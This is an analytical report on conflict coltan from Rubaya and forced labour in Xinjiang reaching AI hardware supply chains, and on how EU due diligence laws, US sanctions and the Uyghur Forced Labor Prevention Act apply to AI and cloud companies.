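Companies still treat a passed audit as proof that the metal is clean. When Global Witness asked Samsung about tantalum from Ningxia Orient, Samsung replied that it had no concerns and pointed to the smelter's audit. The European Union has also recognised RMAP under its minerals law.

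### Two checks that could have caught the ore

An auditor who sees only one smelter's purchases cannot tell whether a mine has sold more than it can produce. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and its owner sells 8 tonnes a month to each of three exporters, each supplying a different smelter. Each smelter's auditor compares 8 tonnes with a capacity of 10 and finds nothing wrong. But the mine has sold 24 tonnes, so at least 14 must have come from somewhere else.

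Finding this out requires adding up all the sales. ITSCI has the records to do so for the ore it tags, and says it checks plausibility for each mine and each transaction. But it refused to give Global Witness the data, citing confidentiality, and Rwanda does not publish each mine's output. The arrival of Better Mining and company-run schemes makes the problem worse, because a mine could stay within its limit under each scheme while selling far too much overall.

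RMI could run this check without showing any smelter what its competitors buy. Its auditors already see each smelter's purchase records, so RMI could combine them in confidence and compare the total for each mine with an independent estimate of the mine's capacity. This would catch the simplest fraud but miss ore sold to smelters outside the programme.

The second check tests the ore itself. German government scientists developed the "analytical fingerprint", which compares the chemical make-up of a sample with that of ore from known mines. The test only works before smelting, which destroys the differences. Specialists widely regard the method as reliable, but according to an expert involved in the matter, Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it and has questioned its accuracy. The method cost millions of dollars to develop but has never been used as intended.

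Some traders already run private tests of this kind. Besides Traxys, the Dubai trader Halcyon cites "geo-fingerprinting" as evidence that coltan it bought from North Kivu did not come from Rubaya. An industry that relies on such tests in its own defence will find it hard to argue that they are too uncertain for routine audits. But private results do not settle where the ore came from, because the accused company chooses which samples to test and which results to release.

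Tests that exporters already pay for can provide a cruder warning sign. Laboratories measure the tantalum content of most coltan before export, and Rwandan ore usually contains much less than Rubaya's. Global Witness saw a report from the testing company Alex Stewart International on a sample with more than 41% tantalum, and says this result should have raised suspicion. The company said it could not comment. An exporter could get around a limit on tantalum content by mixing the rich ore with poorer Rwandan ore, so this test would work best alongside the other two.

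### What connects Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon to Rubaya

All three companies report smelters in their supply chains that, according to Global Witness, processed conflict coltan. Their products may therefore contain tantalum from Rubaya, but this link does not prove that any particular product does, or that the companies knew.

Smelter lists usually cover all of a company's products, so they cannot connect a batch of metal to a particular part. Global Witness writes only that the coltan "may have found its way" to these brands.

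The evidence for Microsoft and Amazon is even less informative about AI hardware. Under the SEC staff's cruise-ship answer, neither has to report on servers it keeps in its own data centres, so their lists may describe games consoles and smart speakers instead. Nvidia's list is more relevant because its filing covers data-centre processors and servers.

Global Witness found shipping records of deliveries from the Ningxia Orient smelter to Samsung and Panasonic subsidiaries in the Philippines, where Samsung makes capacitors. It did not trace any of those capacitors to an Nvidia board. A company that buys capacitors on Nvidia's scale has probably used some tantalum from Rubaya, given Rubaya's share of world supply. But that is an inference from market shares, and it applies equally to large electronics companies that Global Witness didn't name.

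This method of tracing companies also makes it risky for them to name their smelters. Apple stopped listing its smelters in its 2024 report to the SEC, so nobody can use that report to connect the company to Rubaya. Global Witness could link Apple only to Ulba, using Apple's report for 2023.

Apple gave one of the more substantial replies. It said it had told suppliers to make their smelters stop buying 3TG from Congo and Rwanda as the war escalated, because it no longer trusted industry certification. It did not explain how it could ensure this when smelters mix ore from different sources. Ericsson said the smelters had passed their audits but that it would review the cases.

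Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did not answer Global Witness. Amazon responded later, when the Business and Human Rights Centre approached it, but Microsoft still did not, according to the Centre's *DRC/Rwanda*. In its statement of 13 July, Amazon (2026) said that it generally does not buy from mines or smelters and was requesting "additional due diligence" from suppliers connected to the smelters in the investigation. Under the UN Guiding Principles, such a request is an expected first step. Whether it changes anything depends on what Amazon does if the suppliers send back the same audit certificates.

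### Does AI demand raise the price?

AI demand is probably helping to raise tantalum prices, but it is not the only cause and may not be the main one. In a press release carried by allAfrica (2026), Stewart and Thomson of Global Witness cite industry reports that AI servers are increasing demand for tantalum capacitors. They warn that higher prices could give armed groups more reason to seize mines, but they give no figures for how much of the demand comes from AI.

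The market reports partly support this. Argus attributed the 2026 price surge to both capacitor demand and tight supply, while Reuters emphasised fears about supply from Congo after the landslides. Strong demand and tight supply both raise the price of ore, so the price alone cannot show how much each contributed. Better evidence would compare the tonnage of tantalum that capacitor makers buy for AI servers with their other orders and with the ore lost at Rubaya.

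M23's tax was a fixed $7 a kilo, so a higher price alone would also not bring it more money. If the price doubled and output stayed the same, it would still collect $840,000 a month. M23 would gain if it raised the tax, which a higher price would make easier, or if more people came to dig. A higher price would also give other armed groups more reason to fight for the mines. AI companies' growing demand therefore makes checks on the ore more urgent, even if AI accounts for only a modest share of the price.

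### Sanctions on the traders

In August 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned three companies for trading conflict minerals, a more targeted measure than the disclosure rule. They were CDMC, a Congolese company that was North Kivu's largest coltan buyer in 2023, and two Hong Kong traders, East Rise and Star Dragon. The sanctions freeze any US assets the companies hold and bar Americans from doing business with them. They also cover subsidiaries, including a Malaysian subsidiary of East Rise that Global Witness believes shipped much of its coltan to China. CDMC denies trading conflict minerals from Rubaya.

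The main advantage of sanctions is that they punish named buyers without discouraging trade with a whole region. A legitimate mine in Rwanda or Congo can keep selling, as long as it avoids the sanctioned companies. Sanctions also put the burden of proof on the government, which has to identify a culprit, instead of on thousands of manufacturers trying to show that their metal is clean.

But exporters can change buyers quickly. Tawotin, a large Rwandan exporter, had been selling to East Rise. After the sanctions, it sent its coltan to a different trading company and told Global Witness it had switched in order to comply. East Rise lost a supplier, but Tawotin's coltan still reached the market. Tawotin denies having bought conflict minerals from Congo in recent years, so its change of buyer may have been innocent, but a smuggler could avoid the sanctions in the same way.

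ITSCI's suspensions had a similar effect. African Panther stopped shipping to Traxys five days after ITSCI suspended it in March 2025. Within seven weeks Traxys was buying from two other Rwandan companies, Rani Mining and Hillside Mining. Rani had never exported coltan from Rwanda. When a Global Witness researcher claimed to be selling ore from Rubaya, a senior Rani representative said the company was interested in buying it and offered help with crossing the border. Traxys says it had signed contracts with both companies before the suspension and was moving towards suppliers that could name specific mines.

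Global Witness wants buyers to stop taking coltan from Rwanda until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they have checked the ore's origin and grade themselves before export. A boycott without this exception could cut M23's income, but honest miners could also lose their buyers, as they did in 2011. The exception is therefore essential, but it would help miners only if Rwanda allowed independent testing and someone other than the miners paid for it.

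Sanctions on smelters would be harder to evade than sanctions on traders, because an exporter can find a new trader in weeks but only a few plants can process the ore. They would also hurt the United States more, because three of the four smelters in the table are in China, its largest foreign supplier of refined tantalum. A credible threat alone might persuade those smelters to test their ore, but Washington would have to be willing to risk a shortage of the capacitors that its AI industry needs.

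## European due diligence laws and the AI industry

From July 2029, EU law will require the largest AI companies to look for harm in the supply chains behind their hardware. Until then, it requires little of them. The EU's conflict minerals law covers importers of metal and ore but not importers of electronics, and an EU ban on goods made with forced labour does not start until December 2027.

| EU law | Who it covers | What they must do | Enforcement | Applies from |
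|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict Minerals Regulation (2017) | Importers of 3TG ores and metals above set yearly volumes | Trace their supplies, respond to risks, pay for an audit and report | National authorities check importers and order them to fix failures | January 2021 |
| Forced Labour Regulation (2024) | Any company that sells products in the EU or exports them from it | Keep products made with forced labour off the market | Authorities ban the product; member states set penalties for ignoring a ban | 14 December 2027 |
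| Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024, cut back in 2026) | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Find, prevent and reduce harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; compensation where national law makes a company liable | 26 July 2029 |

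### A minerals law that stops at the metal

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2017), usually called the Conflict Minerals Regulation, lists the goods it covers by customs code. The list includes ore, metal powder, bars and wire, but no capacitors, circuit boards or servers. The law therefore imposes duties on a company that imports three tonnes of tantalum powder a year, but not on one that imports only servers, even a million of them.

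Importers must follow the OECD's five steps for minerals from conflict areas anywhere in the world, not just Central Africa. An ore importer must record the country of origin and, if the ore comes from a conflict area, further details such as the mine and the taxes paid along the way. A metal importer must name the smelters and, if it can, collect their audit reports. It does not need its own audit if it shows that all its smelters comply.

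The volume thresholds exempt small importers while covering at least 95% of the tonnage. According to the European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024), only 477 of the 8,286 companies that imported 3TG in 2022 exceeded them. But tonnage is a poor measure of harm. The threshold for tantalum ore, set in 2020, is 100 tonnes a year. At M23's tax of $7 a kilo, 99 tonnes of Rubaya coltan would bring the rebels about $690,000, and the importer would have no duties under this law.

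Enforcement has been slow and mild. When an importer breaks the rules, the national authority sends it a notice of what to fix, and each member state decides whether to take further action. By mid-2023, 12 member states had planned or started checks. In most checks on importers that belonged to an industry due diligence scheme, the importer could not tell the authority which country its minerals came from.

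The Commission's researchers could not attribute any clear effect in mining countries to the law. Few people they interviewed in Congo had heard of it, though many knew the OECD's guidance and the US rule. Europe also buys little directly from Congo, taking 7% of Congo's tantalum exports by value in 2022 and none of its tin. Most EU importers instead buy from smelters outside the EU that often do not fully disclose where their ore comes from, according to IPIS's *The EU Conflict Minerals Regulation*.

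The Commission's review is probably wrong that only 0.04% of EU tantalum imports in 2023 came directly from countries with conflict-affected or high-risk areas. Its figures imply that the EU imported about 9,600 tonnes of tantalum that year, nearly four times Friedline's estimate of world mine production. The review also lists Indonesia and Bolivia, which are known for tin, among the main sources of tantalum, so some rows of the table may have been mixed up. Even an accurate figure would leave out Congolese ore that reached Europe as Chinese or Kazakh metal.

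The Commission pays for a list of conflict-affected and high-risk areas to help importers. At the time of the review, the list included all of Congo but no part of Rwanda, so a buyer of Rubaya coltan smuggled through Rwanda and sold with Rwandan papers would get no warning from it. The list is only a guide, and importers must also look for risks in areas it leaves out.

### EU recognition of smelter audits

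The regulation allows the Commission to recognise industry schemes that meet its requirements. It first recognised one, the smelter audit RMAP, in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025) records that RMI applied in 2019. The Commission told RMI in January 2022 that RMAP did not meet all the criteria, and RMI applied again that May. The Commission had a draft of its favourable assessment by March 2023, over a year before M23 captured Rubaya, but took another two and a half years to issue the decision.

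The decision covers only smelters and refiners that import ore into the EU and follow RMAP. It does not change the duties of companies that import finished metal, which are likely to buy from the Chinese and Kazakh smelters that Global Witness investigated. Importers remain responsible for complying with the law and must still have documents showing the country of origin.

In practice, recognition is likely to weaken that responsibility. In *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025), the Commission tells importers that they can now rely on RMAP to demonstrate compliance. A national inspector with few staff has little reason to check a certificate from a scheme the Commission has recognised. But the Rubaya case showed that such a certificate does not establish where the ore was dug. The Commission itself warned in 2024 against relying too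 heavily on schemes.

The regulation provides for an EU list of responsible smelters, based partly on recognised schemes. A metal importer that buys only from listed smelters would not need its own audit. If the Commission copied RMAP's results, the list could include smelters that Global Witness linked to conflict coltan.

The Commission can also withdraw recognition. If evidence shows repeated or significant failures by companies in a scheme, the Commission must examine whether the scheme is at fault, and it can give the scheme's owner time to fix the problem. Global Witness's findings about smelters that passed their audits seem a good reason to start such an examination. The Commission could sensibly require RMI to add up each mine's sales across all its smelters as a condition of keeping recognition.

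### What the Omnibus left of the due diligence directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is much broader, covering human rights and environmental harm in any industry, in a company's own operations as well as those of its suppliers. Member states must pass national laws to implement it by 26 July 2028 and apply them a year later, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

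The version of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) adopted in 2024 covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken it through a package of amendments called the Omnibus, which became law a year later. The final thresholds cover 70% fewer companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus*. Foreign companies are covered if they have €1.5 billion in EU turnover, however many employees they have, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

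The Commission had proposed that companies concentrate on their direct suppliers. For AI hardware, this would have done more damage than the changes the Commission did get, because a cloud company could have examined the factory that assembles its servers and mostly ignored the smelters and mines. The European Parliament restored a duty to look across the whole supply chain, starting where harm is most likely and most severe.

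Companies still have some choice about which harms to address first. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a company that finds equally likely or equally severe harms in several places may begin with those involving direct business partners. A cloud company might use this to put overwork at a server factory ahead of extortion at a coltan mine, but it would be hard to defend the claim that the two are equally serious.

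The Omnibus also removed a common EU rule on when victims can sue. National law now decides whether a company is liable, so a miner's chances of winning could depend on which country's courts hear the case. If a court finds the company liable, the victim is entitled to full compensation, according to the European Commission.

Under another amendment, a company that cannot stop a supplier's abuses may suspend the relationship instead of ending it, according to JD Supra's *Simplification of EU Sustainability Legislation*. This makes it easier for the supplier to win back its customer, but a long suspension can harm a miner who lives on each week's sales as much as a boycott would.

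### A ban without a duty to check

The Forced Labour Regulation applies to companies of any size. It covers products from any country and companies with no office in the EU, according to Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026). Forced labour anywhere in the supply chain is enough for a ban, as Covington's *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines* (2026) explains, so a finished server could be banned because forced labour was used to mine or refine one of its metals.

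The Commission leads investigations into suspected forced labour outside the EU, and national authorities handle cases inside it. They have to establish that forced labour took place, which will be difficult where investigators cannot work freely. The US ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour instead puts the burden of proof on the importer.

The regulation does not require due diligence, but Jones Day asks whether the Commission's guidelines, published in June 2026, are "mandatory due diligence in disguise". The description is fair for a large electronics company, because a company that never examines its suppliers cannot know whether an authority might ban its products.

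### One US cloud company

Suppose a US cloud company earns €20 billion a year in the EU. A contractor in Taiwan assembles its servers, and the company ships them to its own data centres in Ireland and Virginia. The table shows which EU law would apply to four harms connected to those servers.

| Harm | Conflict Minerals Regulation | Forced Labour Regulation | Due diligence directive |
|---|---|---|---|
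| Rebels tax the coltan used in the capacitors | No, because the company imports servers and not tantalum | Only if forced labour helped produce the ore | Yes, from July 2029 |
| Recruitment debts trap migrant workers at the server factory | No | Probably, from December 2027, for servers sent to Ireland | Yes, from July 2029 |
| Chemicals make workers at a chip factory ill | No | No | Yes, from July 2029 |
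| Generators at a data centre pollute the air nearby | No | No | Probably, from July 2029, if the pollution seriously harms people |

The forced labour ban may not cover the Irish servers. It applies to products that a company places or makes available on the EU market, so a cloud company that buys servers in Taiwan and installs them in its own building could argue that it has not supplied them to anyone. The argument would be weaker if the Taiwanese contractor sold the servers directly to the Irish subsidiary. The servers in Virginia never enter the EU, so the ban does not cover them, even if they serve European customers.

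The directive avoids both problems because whether it applies depends on the company's sales, not on where its servers go. From 2029 the company would have to assess the risks in its tantalum supply, question its capacitor makers and act on what it learned. It would not have to guarantee that its servers contained no Rubaya coltan. The directive does not officially recognise industry schemes, so a regulator could ask for more than a smelter's audit certificate.

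### The gap between goods and services

Many supply chain laws apply to companies that make or sell physical goods, while AI companies mostly sell access to software. Johnston found that this difference often determines whether AI companies have any duties. California's supply chain law, for example, requires large retailers and manufacturers to describe their efforts against slavery and trafficking in the supply chain for "tangible goods offered for sale". Google has to report on its phones, but probably not on the servers behind its AI models. The SEC staff's cruise-ship answer has much the same effect.

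The EU directive closes this gap. It covers suppliers that contribute to "the provision of services", including those that extract raw materials and manufacture parts. Johnston concluded that it would apply to Microsoft and Alphabet, and probably soon to OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston used the old threshold of €450 million in EU turnover, but a large AI developer could still meet the new threshold of €1.5 billion. A company with €10 billion in worldwide revenue would meet it if 15% came from the EU.

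Johnston also found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to be fully meeting the directive's requirements. OpenAI had a supplier code of conduct but published no meaningful data on whether suppliers followed it, and Johnston found no readily apparent code at Anthropic. These findings fairly indicate how much preparation remained in 2025, but they do not show that either company broke the law, because the duties had not started.

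Leasing also makes it unclear which company must report on the chips. If Microsoft owns a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, Johnston thinks OpenAI should presumably report, but finds that the laws are often too vague to settle the question. Under the directive, both could have duties, since Microsoft is a supplier to OpenAI's service. It would make sense for Microsoft to question the chip and server makers, because it has the contracts with them, and for OpenAI to insist on seeing the results, so that neither company can shift responsibility to the other.

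Norway's Transparency Act requires due diligence and lets anyone send a company a written request for information. Johnston concludes that the Act applies to Google and Microsoft, which have offices in Norway, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic. A campaigner could therefore ask Microsoft about tantalum in the servers that its SEC filing can leave out.

### What the French and German laws have done

France's 2017 law covers companies based there that have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm in their operations and supply chains. Victims can sue a company that fails to do so.

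One group has had to pay €8,000 to each of nine employees of its former Turkish subsidiary and €40,000 to their trade union, according to Linklaters' *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. The employees had lost their jobs because they belonged to the union. A court held the parent company at fault because it had left its subsidiaries out of its risk assessment.

The judgment shows that a poor risk assessment can cost a company money, though €112,000 is little to a large group. A miner from Rubaya would have a much harder case than the Turkish workers, whose employer belonged to the group. The miner would have to connect an injury to a cloud company through traders, smelters and component makers.

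Germany's law covers companies with a head office or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there. Johnston finds that Google and Microsoft qualify, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. Companies that break the law risk fines and exclusion from public contracts. But the main duties cover only a company's own operations and direct suppliers. A company generally has to investigate suppliers further up the chain only when it has specific evidence of a problem. Critics cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD transposition* say this focus on direct suppliers encouraged box-ticking. In September 2025 the German government adopted a bill to remove the law's reporting duties and reduce its penalties.

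Johnston argues that the German law could also affect AI developers through their customers. The insurer Allianz uses a version of ChatGPT in its daily work, so it might have to examine OpenAI as a supplier. That duty would plausibly cover OpenAI's own conduct. It is less likely to cover the metal in OpenAI's servers, which comes from several suppliers further away, unless Allianz received specific evidence of abuse. Global Witness's report might count as such evidence if it could be connected to those servers.

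There is little good evidence on whether either law has reduced abuse abroad, or on how many suppliers companies have dropped because of these laws. The 2011 boycott of eastern Congo showed that companies dropping suppliers is a real risk. Regulators could watch for it by asking companies which suppliers they dropped, why, and what they tried first.

### Congo's complaints against Apple

In December 2024 Congo's government tried criminal law instead, filing complaints against Apple subsidiaries in France and Belgium. It accused them of using minerals pillaged from Congo and of misleading customers about how clean their supply chains were. Apple disputed the accusations. French prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, while the Belgian complaint went to an investigating judge.

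The French result is unsurprising, because to show that a company handled pillaged minerals, a prosecutor has to connect its products to stolen ore, which is very hard after smelting. A due diligence case would be easier to prove, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable steps, which its own files can show. But the company would probably be penalized for poor checking, a much less serious accusation than the one Congo wanted a court to hear.

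### The dispute over lighter rules

Supporters of the Omnibus wanted to reduce reporting and stop large companies from passing their duties down to small ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). Small suppliers have a reasonable complaint, because an audit under the Conflict Minerals Regulation costs an estimated €8,000 to €10,000, which is a lot for a small importer, and there are too few qualified auditors. Johnston adds that compliance costs can protect large technology companies from smaller competitors.

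These are good reasons to exempt small companies and to standardise the questions suppliers must answer, but weaker reasons to exempt a company with 4,000 employees and €1 billion in turnover. Higher thresholds also only partly help small suppliers, because the biggest buyers remain covered and will keep sending them questionnaires.

Campaigners see the Omnibus as a retreat under political and corporate pressure. CIDSE's *Turning the CSDDD into Action* calls the directive "still a legal tool worth fighting with", though not the one civil society fought for. Some large businesses had also supported the original version. Companies that have already invested in due diligence have an interest in making competitors do the same.

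The critics are right that the cuts to the due diligence directive undermined an earlier decision. In its 2024 review, the Commission advised against extending the Conflict Minerals Regulation to copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium, partly because the directive would cover harm linked to them. The EU then exempted most companies from the directive and delayed it. Copper is the clearest gap for data centres, because the EU's battery law covers the other three metals. A second review of the Conflict Minerals Regulation is under way, according to Z2Data's *How EU Regulations Are Changing 3TG Conflict Minerals Compliance*, and the Commission should use it to reconsider its 2024 advice.

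## The US ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour

Since June 2022, the United States has barred nearly all goods from Xinjiang under a law that presumes they were made with forced labour. The ban has clearly changed what American companies buy. There is no good evidence that it has reduced forced labour, and Chinese officials have placed people in state-arranged jobs more often since it began.

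Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Jamestown Foundation's *Forced Labor in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region* describes two systems of forced labour there. One put detainees from re-education camps to work. The other, known as labour transfers, trains rural people who are not in detention and places them in jobs. *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China’s Police Apparatus* (2026), published by the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, a US campaign group, cites a former police officer's account that from early 2023 people who had not joined the transfers were locked up for up to 15 days. The Chinese government calls the accusations lies and says its policies in the region fight terrorism.

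### How the presumption works

US law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs ordinarily needs a reasonable suspicion about particular goods to hold them. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2021, makes holding goods much easier. It presumes forced labour in anything made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, or by any company on a government list (Covington, *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape*, 2026).

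An importer can show that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or to a listed company, in which case the Act does not apply, or it can accept the link and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work. The second is almost impossible to prove, because the evidence would have to come from workers who cannot safely complain. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith (2026), members of Congress from both parties say that independent, trustworthy monitoring of labour conditions in China is impossible.

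The ban differs most from Section 1502, the minerals rule, in how it treats a company that does not know where its materials came from. Section 1502 lets the company report this and keep selling, but under the ban, a company that tells customs it does not know the origin of the materials in a suspect shipment loses the shipment.

Customs set out what it expects from importers in June 2026. According to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), an importer whose goods are suspected of a link to Uyghur forced labour has 30 days to respond, and customs is unlikely to accept signed statements, redacted records or untranslated documents. If the importer tries to rebut the presumption of forced labour, missing records from one supplier can cause the whole request to fail. Customs may also use isotopic tests to check whether a sample's chemistry matches the origin stated in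 its documents.

The government names twelve priority sectors, including copper, aluminium, lithium, steel and silica-based products such as polysilicon. Officials look at these sectors first, but Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that being in one does not by itself create a presumption of forced labour.

The list of named companies has more force. It includes companies outside Xinjiang that buy materials from the region or take transferred workers. It grew from 144 names to 187 in August 2026. In October, the government added the biotechnology company BGI and two of its affiliates (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*). The members of Congress wrote that hundreds of other listings were awaiting approval.

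CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, describes a case in which a government listing prompted action that publicity had not. In 2022, researchers linked a German carmaker to a Chinese parts supplier that used labour transfers. The carmaker reported the problem to US customs only after the government listed the supplier in December 2023. It then replaced the part in cars already waiting at American ports.

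### What customs has stopped

Customs publishes running totals. For 2023, the table uses the totals reported in Kharon's *CBP Releases Latest Figures on Forced Labor Enforcement*; for 2025, those reported by RTTNews; and for 2026, those reported in HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026) and by Covington.

| Total since June 2022 | Value of goods stopped for review | Shipments denied entry | Value denied entry |
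|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Over $2 billion | About 2,500 | Over $514 million |
| August 2025 | Almost $3.7 billion | Over 10,000 | Almost $900 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly $4 billion | Over 24,300 | Nearly $1 billion |

The number of denied shipments more than doubled in the last year, but their value barely rose. The newly denied shipments were worth roughly $7,000 each, down from about $90,000 before. Customs is probably stopping many small parcels and far fewer containers. The value of goods stopped for review also fell, from more than $1 billion a year to about $300 million. The government can therefore report record denials while the law affects less trade.

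Electronics made up about 60% ($180 million) of the value of goods stopped between October 2024 and April 2026, according to McAllister and colleagues. That category probably includes solar panels, so the figure gives little information about servers or chips.

Customs now releases a far smaller share of the shipments it stops. By December 2023, it had released slightly over half of the shipments it had decided on. Of the roughly 7,325 it stopped in the 2025 fiscal year, it released about 6.5%, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Officials may have become better at choosing what to stop, or importers may have decided that a small parcel was not worth a legal fight. The public data do not separate goods outside the Act from goods whose importers rebutted the presumption, so they do not show how often rebuttals succeed.

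An importer can also send detained goods to another country, which is the simplest form of displacement to another buyer. In a 2023 KPMG survey cited by CSIS, 45% of companies that had a shipment stopped had done this. The result is visible in supermarket tomato paste labelled as Italian. BBC tests found Chinese tomatoes in some of the paste sold in Britain and the EU, but in none sold in the United States.

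Exporters cannot always find other buyers so easily. *Tracing Sanctions through the Value Chain* (Maystadt, Tsang and Van Biesebroeck, 2026) finds that China's existing exports of cotton goods to the United States fell by 19% after the US banned Xinjiang cotton. The EU had no ban, but its cotton imports from China fell too, most likely because European companies feared for their reputations. The ban was much less effective against indirect trade. US imports from other countries bore little relation to how much Chinese cotton those countries used.

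### Two supply lines for solar panels

Solar panels begin as quartz, which furnaces turn into silicon metal. Chemical plants purify the metal into polysilicon, which other factories melt into ingots, slice into wafers, and make into cells and panels. Xinjiang made 45% of the world's polysilicon in 2020, according to Sheffield Hallam University figures that PV Tech reports.

The largest Chinese panel makers responded to the Act by splitting their production. They set up lines for the US market that use polysilicon from Wacker of Germany, Hemlock of the United States and OCI of South Korea. The panels they sell elsewhere can still contain Xinjiang silicon, so the companies obey US law without giving up their Xinjiang suppliers.

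Even the supply chain for the American market may not be free of forced labour. Bernreuter Research's *New report*, a summary of a 2023 Sheffield Hallam study, explains that many of the companies' factories in Southeast Asia could assemble more panels than they could make wafers or cells for. For example, a site that could assemble 10 million panels a year but make cells for only 6 million would need to bring in cells for the other 4 million to run at full capacity, probably from China, where the polysilicon is harder to trace. No laboratory test can show whether polysilicon came from Xinjiang, according to Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *China’s Solar Industry Redesigned Itself Around U.S. Forced Labor Law*.

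Xinjiang's falling share of the world's capacity to make solar polysilicon is not evidence that its plants made less polysilicon or employed fewer people. The share fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8%, according to Bernreuter figures that CSIS cites. CSIS treats this as a sign that the law is working, but the US Commerce Department found that world polysilicon production had risen by more than 270% since 2020, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Xinjiang made 45 of every 100 tonnes in 2020 and a quarter of 370 tonnes later, its output roughly doubled. The true increase may be smaller, since the later share refers to capacity and some plants may be idle.

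The evidence on silicon metal, the stage before polysilicon, is more discouraging. Xinjiang's share of China's output has risen to 53%. The largest producer, Hoshine, has been barred from the US market since 2021, but the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation reports that its sales grew from 530,000 tonnes that year to more than 1.2 million in 2024, about 90% of it from Xinjiang. In December 2023 a county government agreed to supply workers to a Hoshine plant and held a ceremony to send off 65 of them. The foundation campaigns for tougher enforcement, so it has reason to stress the law's failures, but the sales figures fit the rise in Xinjiang's share of silicon metal.

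### Why nobody has measured the effect on workers

No study appears to have measured whether the Act has made Uyghur workers better or worse off. Maystadt and colleagues measured trade, and most of the CSIS paper is about companies. Researchers cannot interview workers freely in Xinjiang, and a worker who criticised a state placement to a foreigner would take a serious risk. In eastern Congo, by contrast, field teams could ask miners about armed men, and a health survey recorded infant deaths.

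The best available numbers come from the Chinese government, which counts labour transfers. The region's five-year plan projected 13.75 million transfers from 2021 to 2025, or 2.75 million a year. There were 3.2 million in 2023, according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region (2026), and a record 3.4 million in 2025, according to the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation. These figures are in "person-times", so someone officials place twice in a year counts twice. The total could rise without more people being transferred, and it does not show how many would have taken the job freely.

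The rise also does not show that the Act failed, because transfers might have grown faster without it. There is no obvious comparison group, since officials send workers to factories elsewhere in China too. CSIS raises the possibility that US pressure led Beijing to expand the transfers, but it also gives the Act some credit for fewer detentions and checkpoints. That credit seems generous, because other governments were also pressing China and the police officer's testimony suggests that officials replaced mass internment with coercion that is harder to see.

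Researchers could learn more by comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones and checking annual reports and local state media to see whether the listed companies stopped accepting transferred workers. So far there are only scattered examples. Sheffield Hallam found in 2023 that no company using labour transfers in 2021 had announced a change in its recruitment, according to the Energy Institute. CSIS reports that a few companies have since said they refuse transferred workers.

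### From Xinjiang silicon to AI hardware

The silicon in AI processors mostly comes from outside Xinjiang. Chips need polysilicon at least a hundred times purer than solar panels do. Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* puts the realistic limit on purity at 99.999999999% (eleven nines). China made 93.5% of all polysilicon in 2024, according to Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025), but the main producers of chip-grade polysilicon are in the United States, Germany and Japan. The data site PolicyRisk gives Hemlock 28% of the chip-grade market and Wacker about 27%. MarketPublishers' *Global Polysilicon for Electronics Market 2026* estimates that five companies, none of them Chinese, hold about 70%.

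These rough commercial estimates suggest that the producers are a better control point than the tantalum smelters, because they are few and most operate where inspectors can visit and workers can talk. Their main exposure to forced labour is through the silicon metal they buy. Bernreuter concluded in 2025 that the three major producers outside China very likely no longer bought any raw material there.

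Xinjiang materials are more likely to reach an AI server through its cheaper parts. A few Chinese companies also make chip-grade polysilicon, which could end up in the simpler chips that manage power on a circuit board. In 2023, Bernreuter considered it very likely that every polysilicon maker in China bought some silicon metal from Xinjiang. The members of Congress also asked about silane, a silicon gas used in chipmaking. Aluminium and copper from Xinjiang could be in the racks, cooling equipment and cables.

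*US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026) reports that the US government listed Hunan Aihua, one of China's largest capacitor makers, in July 2026. The Act covers goods made even partly by a listed company, so one Aihua capacitor in a power supply is enough to bar a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The ban also covers servers that cloud companies can leave out of their conflict minerals reports, because it applies to goods entering the country whether the importer plans to sell them or keep them in its own data centre. The EU's forced labour ban may not cover servers that a company keeps. But the US ban doesn't apply to a server shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, which never passes through US customs. A manufacturer could therefore keep parts made with forced labour out of servers for Virginia and still use them in servers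 for Malaysia, as solar panel makers do with their panels. It probably wouldn't split production to avoid replacing a capacitor, which costs little and has many other suppliers. Splitting production makes more sense for a material that is hard to replace or much cheaper from Xinjiang.

### China's pressure on companies that comply

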